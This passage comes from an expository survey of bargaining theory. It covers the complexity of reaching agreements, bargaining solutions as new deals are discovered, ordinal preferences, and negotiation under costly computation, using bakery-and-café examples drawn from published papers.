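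(77/256) × 2^m − 2

deals. For 20 items that is 315,390 deals, or 219 days at one deal a minute, although 20 transfers are enough to turn any allocation into any other. The same bound applies if the parties cannot make payments and every deal has to be a Pareto improvement.

The two restrictions have this effect only in combination. If the parties accepted temporary losses, they could move the items one by one in at most 20 steps. If they could move several items together, they could go from the first allocation to the last in a single deal that benefits them. But both restrictions have reasons. With 20 items and two parties, there are only 20 single transfers to consider at any point, against more than a million deals of any size. And a party that accepts a temporary loss has no assurance that the other will propose the later deals that make up for it. The agents in the previous section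 that refused small losses from the mediator had a similar reason.

Dunne calls the utilities in his construction "highly artificial". A party in the example can be worse off for receiving an item, which is odd if it could simply leave the item unused. He therefore proved a second bound for parties who never lose by receiving something. This bound is much smaller but still exponential. It is (77/128) × 2^(m/2) − 3 deals when the number of items, m, is even and at least 14, which gives 613 deals for 20 items. In some cases no acceptable path exists, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard even for two such parties.

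With more parties, limiting how many can join each deal has a similar effect. Dunne constructs cases in which k parties can reach an allocation in one deal if they all take part. If at most k − 1 can join each deal, they need exponentially many deals, and if at most k − 2 can, they can never reach it.

### How much the parties have to tell each other

Even if the parties could compute anything instantly, sign any deal in one step and always told the truth, they would still have to find out which deal is best. If L items are on the table, a party might receive any of 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles, and its preferences may include a separate value for each. With 30 items, that is more than a billion numbers. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the allocation with the largest surplus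 must, in the worst case, convey as much information as one party's complete list of values, whatever sequence of questions it uses.

An example with two items shows why. The bakery and the café are dividing an oven and a van. The bakery values the oven at 3, the van at 2 and the pair at 9, and the café's values exactly offset the bakery's.

| Bakery gets | Café gets | Bakery's value | Café's value | Total |
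|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oven and van | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Oven | Van | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Van | Oven | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Oven and van | Nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |

All four allocations are equally good. But if any one of the bakery's three positive values were higher by 1, the allocation in that row would be the only best one. So if the bakery and the café left one of these values unsettled in their conversation, they could choose the wrong allocation. The same is possible with any number of items and any list of values for the bakery. All the allocations tie if the café's value for each bundle equals the bakery's value for everything minus the bakery's value for the remaining items.

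The full argument uses two different lists the bakery might have, v and w. Suppose the conversation runs identically when the bakery has v and the café has the list matching v, and when the bakery has w and the café has the list matching w. What each party says depends only on its own list and on what it has heard. So the conversation would also run identically, and end in the same allocation, if the bakery had v and the café had the list matching w, or if the bakery had w and the café had the list matching v. In the first of these mixed cases, the best allocation gives the bakery the bundle for which v exceeds w by the most. In the second, it gives the bakery the bundle for which v exceeds w by the least. One allocation cannot be best in both cases, because v and w agree on the empty bundle and disagree on some other, so the difference between them is not the same for every bundle. The conversation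 must therefore be different for each possible list, and it has to carry enough information to tell all the lists apart.

Nisan and Segal connect this to Friedrich Hayek's argument for markets, that prices summarise knowledge too extensive to send to a central planner. They prove that any conversation that identifies the best allocation also reveals prices at which each party would choose the bundle it receives. One price per good is enough in the textbook market, but with general preferences over indivisible items, each party may need its own price for every bundle. The list of prices is then as long as the list of values it was supposed to summarise. Segal later extended the link between communication and prices from maximising surplus to a large class of rules for choosing an outcome.

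Settling for less than the best agreement often does little to reduce the communication needed. Two parties can always secure half of the largest possible surplus by each reporting how much they value the whole collection and giving everything to whoever values it more. Neither party can get more from any division than from having everything, so the largest surplus is at most the sum of those two numbers. Nisan and Segal show that to guarantee any more than half, the parties may need to exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. For 30 items, that is about 155 million bits.

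Communication and computation can be hard independently of each other. When clauses interact only in pairs, a party can easily send its complete preferences, but finding the best contract is still hard. In Nisan and Segal's problem, the parties have unlimited computing power, and the only difficulty is that the messages they must send are too long.

### Preferences that make the problem easy

The parties need to communicate far less when they know in advance what form their preferences take. If values are additive, one party can describe all of its values with L numbers, one per item. One price per item is also enough when the items are substitutes in the strict sense that a higher price for one item never makes a party want less of another. If the items are identical, as with sacks of flour, finding the exact optimum can still take L numbers, but Nisan and Segal show that the parties can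 get within any fixed percentage of it using roughly as many bits as it takes to announce an allocation.

The computation becomes easy when the parties can divide the goods and their utilities are additive. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, writes Nash's problem as

maximise log(u1 − d1) + log(u2 − d2) over the feasible set.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which point is best. The sum is dome-shaped and the feasible set is convex, which makes this a *convex program*. It has no local optima worse than the solution, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill approaches the solution. Fast methods can solve it to any desired accuracy if they can quickly check whether a proposed point is feasible. Vazirani shows that a standard linear-programming solver is enough for two parties whose constraints are all linear.

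The number of possible agreements does not matter here. In one of Vazirani's examples, two parties share a network with limited capacity on each link, and each wants to send as much as possible from its own starting point to its own destination. They can divide the capacity in infinitely many ways, but the list of constraints is only as long as a description of the network.

A three-issue example shows what such a solution looks like. Suppose the bakery and the café rent an oven, a storeroom and a van together for two weeks and have to divide the time on each. If they don't reach an agreement, neither can use any of the three.

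| Resource | Bakery's value for all of it | Café's value for all of it | Bakery's value ÷ café's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Storeroom | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Van | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |

The last column gives how much utility the bakery loses for each unit the café gains. This loss is smallest for oven time and largest for van time, so on the Pareto frontier the café gets no storeroom time until it has all the oven time, and no van time until it has all the storeroom time. The parties only have to decide how much to transfer in that order. If the café gets just the oven time, the bakery's utility is 5 and the café's is 1, with a product of 5. Adding a quarter of the storeroom time changes the utilities to 4.5 and 1.125. This is the Nash solution, because it gives the highest product, about 5.06. Adding half of the storeroom time instead gives a product of 5 again.

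In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) use the same ranking to work out what parties will offer when they bargain in turns. In a *package deal*, each offer covers all the issues, and the other side must accept or reject it as a whole. The numbers in the table come from one of their examples. The bakery proposes first. If the café refuses, a week passes and half of every resource is lost. The café then makes the last offer and can claim everything that is left, which is worth 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875 to it. The bakery's first offer must therefore give the café 0.875. The bakery loses least by giving up seven eighths of the oven time, which leaves it with 5.125.

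If they settled each resource separately, the café could hold out for half of each. It would again get 0.875, but the bakery would get only 3. Bundling the oven with the storeroom and settling the van separately would give the bakery 3.75. Fatima and colleagues prove that the package deal is always Pareto optimal in this model and never worse for either party than settling the issues in separate groups. In this example, though, the party that makes the first offer gets the whole benefit of bundling.

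With more rounds, the bakery reasons backwards from the deadline and repeats the calculation for each round. The number of steps is roughly the number of issues times the number of rounds, so 100 issues and 20 rounds take a few thousand. The shortcut depends on both additivity and divisibility. Without divisibility, the bakery has to choose which whole items to hand over, which is the NP-hard knapsack problem. The ranking still gives a good answer when there are many small items, because it divides at most one of them. The bakery can hand over that item whole and lose no more than the item's value compared with the best possible offer.

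### Worst cases and ordinary negotiations

A problem can be NP-hard even if the cases that take a long time to solve are rare. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether furniture can be divided into two groups with the same total price. But a hundred pieces with three-digit prices can be grouped in so many ways that an equal split almost certainly exists if the total is even, and a computer can find one in moments by building a table of the totals that different groups add up to.

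The other results also rest on unusual preferences. Dunne's longest paths arise only if total utility drops whenever the parties leave one winding route. In Nisan and Segal's proof, the café's values offset the bakery's in every possible division, so no division is obviously bad. In most real negotiations, the parties can dismiss the great majority of divisions without discussing them. Nisan and Segal did extend their result from the worst case to averages, but they do not claim that the probability distributions over preferences they used are realistic. For some such distributions, the expected number of bits grows exponentially if the parties are to do better on average than by giving everything to one of them.

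Worst-case results rule out an all-purpose procedure. In an auction for radio licences, for example, a licence for one region may be worth more to a bidder who also wins the neighbouring region. The auction's designer cannot guarantee a near-best outcome for every set of preferences the bidders might have. Nisan and Segal conclude that a designer can hope to avoid enormous amounts of communication only by focusing on preferences known to belong to some easier class.

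*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) shows that a procedure can skip many possible agreements when preferences are orderly. Its agents negotiate about issues that depend on each other, such as a computer's processor and its operating system, and know nothing about each other's preferences. The protocol puts the issues in random order and builds a tree of partial contracts. In each round, each agent proposes the branch that contains the best outcome still open to it, and the tree grows only from branches that both agents have proposed at some point. When the agents reach a complete contract, they look for changes that would make it Pareto optimal.

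In most negotiations that Li and colleagues tested, the agents compared far fewer outcomes than an exhaustive search would have. But each agent must be able to find the best way to complete any partial contract quickly. This is easy if its preferences form a chain, where, for example, the processor affects the choice of operating system but not the reverse. If every issue affects every other, completing a partial contract can be as hard as finding the best contract from scratch.

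## Choosing an agreement while new options keep appearing

Parties who cannot examine a whole agreement space have to choose among the deals they have found so far. As they search, the feasible set they know about grows, and their bargaining solution may select a different point. This change can leave one party worse off than if nobody had found the new deal, even though the deal can only add to what the parties could achieve together.

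### Conditions on a growing set

Let S be the set of utility pairs that the parties know about at first, and let T be the larger set after a discovery, with the same disagreement point d. Theorists have proposed several conditions on how the choice may change:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, Nash's second condition, means here that a discovery either leaves the choice alone or moves it to a point that was not available before.
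- *Individual monotonicity* is the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky put in its place. Suppose the most that the first party could get is the same in S and T, and whatever the first party gets, the second can get at least as much in T as in S. Then the second party must not do worse in T. The same holds with the parties exchanged.
- *Strong monotonicity* requires that nobody does worse in T than in S.
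- The *step-by-step condition* applies when T offers both parties more than the solution of S. They can then settle S first, treat the result as a new disagreement point and bargain over T from there, and they must end up where they would have by bargaining over T directly.

Ehud Kalai introduced the last two conditions in 1977. In *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (2012), Rachmilevitch paraphrases strong monotonicity as the requirement that "no one should get hurt" when more options become available.

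The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* uses the *ideal point*, at which each party gets the most it could from any deal acceptable to the other. The ideal point is usually not feasible. The solution is the furthest feasible point on the line from d to the ideal point, so both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

### A reason to hide a discovery

Suppose the bakery and the café have found three deals, which would give them gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0) over no contract, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They can use lotteries, and either can throw utility away (*free disposal*), so (75, 60) is feasible too. Nash's solution is (75, 75), where the product of their gains is 5,625. The ideal point is (100, 100), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also (75, 75).

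Now somebody discovers a deal worth (100, 70). Its product is 7,000, higher than that of any lottery between it and the other deals, so Nash's solution moves there. The bakery gains 25 and the café loses 5. Yet for any given amount the bakery gets, the most the café could get is at least as high as before the discovery, and for many amounts it is higher. Individual monotonicity rules out a loss for the café in this situation, so Nash's solution violates that condition.

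The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is better for the café. The ideal point is still (100, 100), so the parties must gain equally. The new frontier is the line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), on which the café gets 100 − 0.3u when the bakery gets u. Setting the two equal gives u = 100/1.3, or about 76.9 for each. The parties reach this point by drawing lots, with a 77% chance of the new deal and a 23% chance of the deal worth (0, 100).

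If the café had found the new deal and expected Nash's solution to apply, it would have done better to keep the deal to itself. For the same reason, it has no incentive to search a part of the agreement space that is likely to contain deals like this one.

The motive would disappear if the numbers were amounts of money and the parties could pay each other. The largest surplus would rise from 150 to 170, and both solutions would divide it equally, so each party would get 85 instead of 75. The conflict arises when the parties cannot compensate each other, or when a payment is worth much less to the recipient than to the payer.

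### A reason to look for extreme deals

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution creates a different incentive. Suppose the best deal so far gives each party 100, and no other deal gives either party more. Both solutions select that deal. The bakery then thinks of a deal that gives it 200 and the café 0, perhaps one in which the café becomes a branch of the bakery.

The new frontier runs from (100, 100) to (200, 0), and the gains on it always add up to 200. Their product is highest at (100, 100), so Nash's solution does not change. But the ideal point has moved from (100, 100) to (200, 100), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives the bakery twice as much as the café, at about (133.3, 66.7). The café loses a third of its gain because of a deal that is worth nothing to it. Individual monotonicity does not rule this out, because it applies only if the bakery's maximum gain stays the same.

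Defenders of the rule argue that a party with more to hope for sacrifices more when it compromises. In an open-ended space, though, a party can give itself more to hope for by inventing new deals. The bakery would therefore benefit from spending its time on deals lopsided in its own favor, even though the parties will never sign them as they stand.

Nash's solution is less vulnerable to this tactic, but not immune to it. The table shows what happens if the extreme deal is worth more to the bakery and still worth nothing to the café.

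| Bakery's gain from the extreme deal | Nash's solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 and 100 | 133.3 and 66.7 |
| 300 | 150 and 75 | 180 and 60 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 55.6 | 526.3 and 52.6 |

Nash's solution starts to change once the extreme deal is worth more than 200, because a lottery can then give the bakery a lot with little expected loss to the café. In the second row, the parties sign the extreme deal with probability one quarter. If they rule out lotteries, the product of their gains from the extreme deal is zero, so it cannot affect Nash's solution.

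### Equal gains

Kalai's *egalitarian solution* is the furthest feasible point at which both parties gain the same amount over d. It satisfies strong monotonicity because it always lies on the same line from d, and enlarging the feasible set can only let the parties go further along that line.

| Rule | First example, before | First example, after | Second example, before | Second example, after |
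|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75, 75 | 100, 70 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 75, 75 | 76.9, 76.9 | 100, 100 | 133.3, 66.7 |
| Egalitarian | 75, 75 | 76.9, 76.9 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

Under this rule, revealing a discovery never leaves a party worse off, and an extreme deal benefits the party that came up with it only if it benefits the other party equally.

One drawback is that the parties may have to waste part of the gain. If the only deal they know is worth (100, 70), the egalitarian solution is (70, 70), and the bakery has to throw away 30. Letting the bakery keep the 30 would not hurt the café, but the bakery could then lose when a new deal is discovered. If the parties found a deal worth (70, 100), equal gains would mean a coin toss between the two deals, worth 85 to each party, and the bakery would lose 15.

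Every rule that always selects a point on the Pareto frontier has this problem, and will sometimes leave a party worse off after a new deal is discovered. Such a rule must choose (100, 70) when that is the only deal, and (70, 100) when that is the only deal. If both deals are available and neither party may be worse off than with one of them alone, each party must get at least 100. This is impossible, because no lottery between the two deals gives the parties more than 170 in total.

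The egalitarian solution's other drawback is that it requires the two sides' gains to be comparable. Tripling all the café's utilities does not change which deal the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects. But in the first example, before the discovery, it would move the egalitarian solution to a lottery worth 90 to the bakery and 90 to the café on its new scale. The café's 90 equals 30 on its old scale, down from 75. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this as a split within bargaining theory. In the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities have no meaning beyond one person's preferences, while the egalitarian solution requires them to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

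The parties need not agree that their scales are comparable, however. Each rule in Kalai's larger family of *proportional solutions* fixes a ratio of gains, such as two to one, and chooses the largest feasible gains in that ratio. Every such rule satisfies strong monotonicity, so if the parties settle the ratio before they start searching, neither will lose from a later discovery, even if the ratio was arbitrary. They will still argue about the ratio, and each has a reason to misstate what a deal is worth to it.

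### Signing something in the meantime

Parties who expect to find better deals may want to sign a provisional one first, so that they have an agreement if talks collapse before the search is over. But a provisional contract changes the disagreement point and so may change the final result.

In the first example, suppose the parties provisionally sign the (75, 75) deal and then discover one worth (100, 70). Bargaining from (75, 75), they would reach about (79.2, 76.3) under either Nash's or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Without the provisional contract, Nash's solution would have given the bakery 100, so a bakery that expected the discovery would refuse to sign. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the café would object instead, since it would have got 76.9 by waiting rather than 76.3. Under the egalitarian solution, each party gets 76.9 whether or not they signed.

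Rachmilevitch studies a similar case, in which the parties know that all the deals in S are possible but are not yet sure about the additional ones in T. In the second example, they might be waiting for a lawyer to tell them whether the extreme deal is legal. Suppose they consider a contract that guarantees each of them 50 if talks break down. Under the egalitarian solution, they would still end at (100, 100) whatever the lawyer says. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the guarantee would reduce the bakery's gain from 133.3 to 116.7 if the extreme deal turned out to be legal. A guarantee of 37 for the bakery and 10 for the café would leave the Kalai–Smorodinsky result unchanged whether or not the extreme deal was legal, but such a contract is not always possible under that solution.

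The main theorem in Rachmilevitch's article is that, among rules that meet three mild conditions, only the proportional solutions do this. The conditions are that nobody gets less than at the disagreement point, that adding a constant to a party's utilities does not matter, and that a slight change in the feasible set changes the outcome only slightly. The parties do not have to agree on how likely the additional deals are. The result also holds when lotteries are excluded, and Rachmilevitch considers excluding them realistic because people may find some issues too important to gamble on.

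The parties could instead write one agreement for each answer the lawyer might give. Rachmilevitch replies that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they give no protection if talks collapse before the answer arrives. These contracts are also hard to write in an open-ended space, because the parties cannot describe a deal that nobody has thought of.

*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* weakens Kalai's step-by-step condition and combines it with several classical axioms. Only two rules satisfy all of these conditions: the egalitarian solution, and the rule that picks the deal with the largest sum of utilities among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. The second rule would move the parties to (100, 70) in the first example, so it does not protect the café.

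### Choosing from a finite list

In many negotiations, the parties must choose one contract from a finite list and cannot use lotteries, so the feasible set consists of separate points. If the list contains only two deals, worth (100, 50) and (50, 100), Nash's third condition requires equal gains, but neither deal provides them. The Nash product is 5,000 for both, so it cannot break the tie.

De Jonge takes a different approach in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*, starting from the question of how far a negotiating agent should concede. The paper builds on earlier work by de Jonge and Zhang, which turns the bargaining problem into a *concession game* where both agents choose how far they are willing to concede.

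This game can have several Nash equilibria. In the original negotiation, deals A, B and C give the bakery and the café gains of (8, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 5). If the bakery insists on A and the café is willing to concede that far, neither can do better by changing its own choice. The café would lose its gain of 1 by holding out for more. B and C are equilibria for the same reason.

De Jonge chooses between the equilibria by assuming that an agent will play either side of the game equally often. An agent that is the bakery half the time and the café half the time would gain an average of 4.5 from always settling on A, 4 from B and 3 from C. Each average is half the sum of the two gains, so the agent prefers the equilibrium with the largest sum. Both agents reason this way and select A, although B has the largest Nash product. De Jonge concludes that purely self-interested agents should maximise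 the sum of their utilities in most cases. An exception is a deal that leaves one side worse off than no agreement, which that side would refuse however large the sum was.

The assumption about roles suits a program whose designer will use it on both sides of many negotiations, as happens in tournaments. It also removes the motive to hide discoveries, as long as the agent does not yet know which side it will be on. In the first example, finding the (100, 70) deal raises the agent's average gain from 75 to 85. But a café that will never be a bakery gets 1 from deal A instead of 3 from deal B, and a higher average across the two roles does not help it. The argument also requires both roles' utilities to be on the same scale, as any comparison of sums does.

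### Rankings instead of numbers

People find it much easier to say which of two contracts is better than by how much. Preferences that only rank the options are called *ordinal*. They would be convenient when new deals keep appearing, because a party could insert each one into its ranking.

Nash's framework cannot work with rankings alone. Suppose two people divide a dollar, and each person's utility is his share, so the frontier is the line u1 + u2 = 1. Now replace u1 with √u1, and u2 with 1 − √(1 − u2). Both changes preserve the person's ranking of the shares. A division that gives the first person x now has utilities √x and 1 − √x, which still add up to 1, so the feasible set is unchanged. A rule that depends only on this set must select the same point. But the point (0.5, 0.5) used to represent 50 cents each, and now it represents 25 cents for the first person and 75 for the second. The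 only points that still represent the same outcomes are the corners, where one person gets everything or neither gets anything. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no rule for two parties can depend on rankings alone and always give both a gain.

*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) shows how much the familiar solutions rely on information beyond each person's ranking of outcomes. In its example, two people divide a cake without lotteries. The first person's utility is his percentage share, and the second person's is the square of hers. Nash's solution gives the first person 33.3% of the cake, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 38.2%. If the second person's utility is instead her share, her ranking is the same, but both solutions divide the cake equally. Squaring her share expresses a taste for risk, which a ranking of shares leaves out.

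Shapley's theorem does not cover finite lists of deals, where a party can count how many deals it ranks above any given one. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) examines two parties who take turns making offers from such a list. When they know each other's rankings, they have equilibrium strategies that almost always lead to the same outcome as an established bargaining rule.

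Counting has its own weakness, which is that a party can change the result by adding options. Suppose both parties go down their rankings at the same pace until they have both reached the same deal. The bakery ranks its deals A, B, D, C and the café ranks them C, B, D, A, so they meet at B in the second step. Now suppose the bakery first adds three slightly cheaper versions of A, which it ranks second, third and fourth. The café ranks the cheapest of them right after D and reaches it in the fourth step, before the bakery has reached B. The parties therefore sign a deal almost identical to A, the bakery's first choice. In an open-ended space, anyone can produce minor variants like these with almost no effort.

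### Building the options from the demands

Zhang and Zhang avoid Shapley's result by adding a different kind of information. Each party states its demands as logical sentences and ranks them by how firmly it will defend them. The feasible set consists of all combinations of mutually consistent demands, rather than being given in advance.

In their example, a couple is planning next year's budget. The husband wants a new car and, less urgently, a holiday at home. The wife's demands, in order, are a holiday in Europe, a redecorated kitchen and no bank loan. Both know that they cannot take two holidays in one year and that a car and a European holiday together would require a loan. They rank these facts above all their demands.

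The rule compares the two lists level by level:

1. The shared facts are consistent with each other, so they stay.
2. The car and the European holiday are compatible if the couple takes out a loan, so they stay too.
3. The holiday at home contradicts the European one, so the parties cannot both keep their third level. The comparison ends here.
4. The rule then finds every deal that preserves the levels kept so far and otherwise satisfies as many demands as possible, with the higher-ranked ones first. It keeps whatever all of these deals have in common.

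In the only deal that qualifies here, the couple buys the car, goes to Europe, redecorates the kitchen and borrows the money. Five demands and two facts were enough to find it, and nobody had to list possible budgets or assign a number to any of them.

Step 4 can discard a lot. If the husband had ranked the holiday at home above the car, the two holidays would have clashed at the second level. Three deals would have qualified, with only the kitchen in common, so the couple would have agreed on the kitchen alone. Zhang and Zhang prove only that the result is *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning that no other consistent agreement lets both parties keep more complete levels from the top of their lists. They also prove a limited form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which covers removing demands from the bottom of the lists.

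The rule does not satisfy strong monotonicity either. Suppose the couple in the original example learns that they can have two holidays if they leave the kitchen as it is. Every earlier budget is still possible, but two deals now preserve the car and the European holiday, one with the kitchen and the other with the second holiday. Neither extra is in both deals, so the rule drops both. The wife loses her kitchen because an option was added, and the husband gains nothing, so she would have had a reason to hide the option from him if she had found out about it first.

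The result also depends on how the parties word their demands. Suppose the bakery demands an exclusive contract and weekly payment, the café demands a non-exclusive contract and daily delivery, and each ranks its two demands equally. The rule drops the clashing demands and keeps weekly payment and daily delivery. If each party had instead joined its demands into one sentence with "and", the two sentences would have contradicted each other, and the parties would have agreed on nothing. This is a serious weakness when agreements are texts, because people can word the same demands in many ways.

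Each party can also gain by adjusting its ranking. If both put the disputed demand last, neither gets it, but if only one moves it to the top, that party wins it. Zhang and Zhang therefore advise negotiators to reveal their demands but not how they rank them. They say the talks break down if both parties put the disputed demand at the top. By their own definition, however, the parties would lose only that demand and keep the rest, as the bakery and the café did when they listed their demands separately, so insisting on it would carry no risk.

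The computation is hard even though the input is short. The parties can find the last level they can both keep by repeatedly halving the range of possible levels, which takes about ten checks for contradictions when there are a thousand levels. But each check may be slow, since deciding whether a set of logical sentences is consistent is NP-hard in general. Zhang and Zhang show that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a proposed combination of demands counts as a deal.

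*Bargaining Amalgamation* generates options from the parties' first proposals instead. Each later proposal must blend the two, though not necessarily equally, and the parties only have to say which blends they prefer. Neither method would have led the bakery and the café to consider a counter inside the café unless someone had already proposed or demanded something like it.

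## When thinking about deals is costly

Before the bakery and the café can agree on a counter inside the café, somebody has to think of it and work out what it would earn. A self-interested party may prefer to use its thinking time to prepare for the talks to fail instead of looking for a better deal, so its choice of what to compute is a move in the game, like an offer or a refusal.

### Choosing what to compute

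*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) studies two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their orders and vehicles. Each company's agent has an *anytime algorithm*, which always has a usable plan ready and improves it the longer it runs. The agents have a fixed number of computing steps before a deadline, and can use each step on their own company's delivery plan, the other company's plan or a joint plan. Computing doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, but a step used on one plan can't be used on another. At the deadline, one agent proposes its joint plan and offers the other a payment for carrying it out. If the other refuses, each company uses its own plan, and the value of that plan is its *fallback*.

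To decide where to compute, an agent needs to predict what more computing will yield. It uses a *performance profile*, a record of how quickly the algorithm improved its plans on earlier problems. Larson and Sandholm arrange this record as a tree. Each branch gives the probability of reaching a certain value at the next step, given the results so far.

An agent's strategy specifies which plan to work on after each possible result, what to offer and what to accept. *Bargaining with limited computation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) introduced the term *deliberation equilibrium* for a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing how it computes, how it bargains or both.

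An agent that knows it will only receive an offer should spend every step on its own plan, because only a better fallback can improve its position. If the agents can predict exactly what computing will yield, the proposer also works on only one plan. It chooses its own plan unless the joint plan's final value, minus the other agent's fallback, exceeds what it could achieve alone. In that case it works on the joint plan, and the companies carry out a plan that only one of them has worked on.

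When the results are uncertain, the proposer may also work on the other side's problem. Suppose the bakery and the café each have two hours to plan their deliveries, and the bakery will make the only offer. The bakery has already finished its own plan, which is worth 5. A joint plan would be worth 20 after one hour of work and 21 after two. The café will spend both hours on its own plan, which will be worth either 4 or 12, depending on the day's orders. The bakery knows the orders but would need an hour to work out which value will result.

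| Chance that the café's plan is worth 4 | Bakery's second hour | Bakery's best offer | Bakery's average result | Café's average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Joint plan | 4 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| 1/2 | Café's problem | 4 or 12, as needed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 1/4 | Joint plan | 12 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 1/4 | Café's problem | 4 or 12, as needed | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The bakery does better by studying the café's problem in both cases, but the effect on the total differs. If the chance that the café's position is weak is one half, a bakery that hasn't studied the problem offers 4, and the café refuses whenever its own plan is worth 12. Studying the problem lets them reach a deal in those cases too. If the chance is one quarter, the bakery would have offered 12 anyway, so studying the problem only lets it offer less when the café's position is weak. The bakery gains 1, the café loses 2,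 and the joint plan is worse than it could have been.

This kind of study requires the other side's data. Even then, an algorithm that makes random choices could give the café a different plan from the one the bakery finds. In later work, Larson and Sandholm therefore let agents explore which results the other side might have reached.

The agents' choices become harder to predict if neither knows who will make the offer. In one of Larson and Sandholm's examples, one agent does best by matching how the other divides its time, while the other does best by avoiding a match, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Finding an equilibrium can also take far more computing than the agents can do during the talks. When results are uncertain, the time Larson and Sandholm's method takes grows exponentially with the number of steps, so agents would have to work out their strategies in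 advance.

### Why the agents wait

In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002), Larson and Sandholm let the agents bargain while they compute. The agents take turns, and one may make an offer after each computing step. Neither can see what the other has computed. The agents generally compute without making offers until the deadline, when one of them makes a single offer.

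Suppose the bakery has the last turn, everyone can predict the results of computing, and the café makes an offer an hour before the deadline. The café needs a joint plan to make an offer, so the bakery learns that the café used at least one step on a joint plan instead of its own. The bakery refuses, waits, and on the last turn offers the café only as much as its weakened fallback is worth. The café would have done better to keep working on its own plan. The bakery has no reason to make an early offer either. The café would refuse anything below the fallback it expects to have at the deadline, and if the café accepted, the bakery would conclude that it had offered too much.

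If the deadlines differ, the agents wait for the earlier one. The agent with more time can keep improving its own plan afterwards, but the other agent may still have the advantage if it makes the offer at the earlier deadline. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, had found a similar delay in a model where the parties simply divide a gain and keep their deadlines private. In that model, everyone waits until the first deadline because an earlier offer would suggest that the proposer was running out of time. The party who faces that deadline then concedes everything.

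The delay result depends on several assumptions. In Larson and Sandholm's model, waiting does not reduce the value of a deal, whereas Rubinstein's bargainers agree at once because delay shrinks what they are dividing. Even if waiting did reduce the value, the parties might not agree sooner, since Sandholm and Vulkan find that the effect of private deadlines usually overrides impatience. The plans must also keep improving. Larson and Sandholm find that an earlier agreement is possible if they all stop improving before the deadline. Finally, the result assumes that the parties cannot watch each other compute. If they could, an early offer would reveal nothing new.

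A more serious limitation for large agreement spaces is that an offer in this model names only a payment, while in most of the negotiations described earlier it is a whole contract. The other side can use such an offer to guess the proposer's preferences, and it may lead to a better contract that neither party had considered. Parties who stayed silent until the deadline would lose these benefits.

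The model also gives all the gains from cooperation to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose instead that the parties divide the gains equally. If the joint plan is worth V and the fallbacks are f1 and f2, the first party receives

f1 + (V − f1 − f2)/2 = (V + f1 − f2)/2.

Both parties now have a reason to work on the joint plan. But the first party gains no more from adding 2 to the joint plan than from adding 2 to its own fallback, which nobody will use if they agree.

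### Who pays for a joint discovery

Under equal division, a party that improves the joint plan bears the whole cost of finding the improvement but receives only half of the gain. If a discovery costs c and is worth G to the two parties together, each will search only when c < G/2, although the search is worthwhile for them jointly whenever c < G. Suppose an architect would charge 30 to design a counter that fits inside the café, and the counter would be worth 50. Whichever party hired the architect would pay 30 and receive 25, so neither does. The other party would have no reason to reimburse the fee afterwards, because it would already be spent and the two would be bargaining only over gains still to come.

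If the fee were 20, either party would gain by hiring the architect, but each would prefer the other to do it, because the one that paid would gain 5 and the other 25. If they don't coordinate, each may wait for the other, or both may hire an architect and waste 20.

The parties can fix this by sharing the cost of the search. A party that pays c/2 and receives G/2 will search exactly when c < G. This works well for an architect's invoice but is harder to arrange for hours of thought, because the bakery can't check how long or how hard the café looked for better terms. The parties also have to agree on the arrangement before the search begins, which itself takes effort.

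*Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997) studies this last difficulty. In its model, both parties must pay something, such as the cost of legal advice, before they can negotiate. Suppose a contract would create a surplus of 100, split equally, and preparing to negotiate costs the café 60 and the bakery 10. The total cost is only 70, but the café would lose 10, so it stays away. The bakery could contribute 20, leaving the café with a gain of 10 and itself with 20. But a promise to contribute is itself a contract, and the parties have to prepare for that negotiation too. If the bakery can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer there, it will contribute only enough for the café to break even, so the café can't recover even a small cost of preparing. A further agreement to cover that cost would raise the same problem.

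Anderlini and Felli show that a whole hierarchy of such agreements would fail under two bargaining procedures. Other procedures could do better. If the parties split the 30 gained from cost sharing equally, each would get 15 and would willingly pay 5 to arrange it. Anderlini and Felli also assume that everyone knows the size of the surplus, so they note that their model doesn't directly cover the cost of finding out what a deal is worth, although they expect similar results. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2006) presents the argument as a challenge to the Coase theorem, which holds that parties with clear property rights will reach an efficient outcome if bargaining is free.

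### Thinking to avoid exploitation

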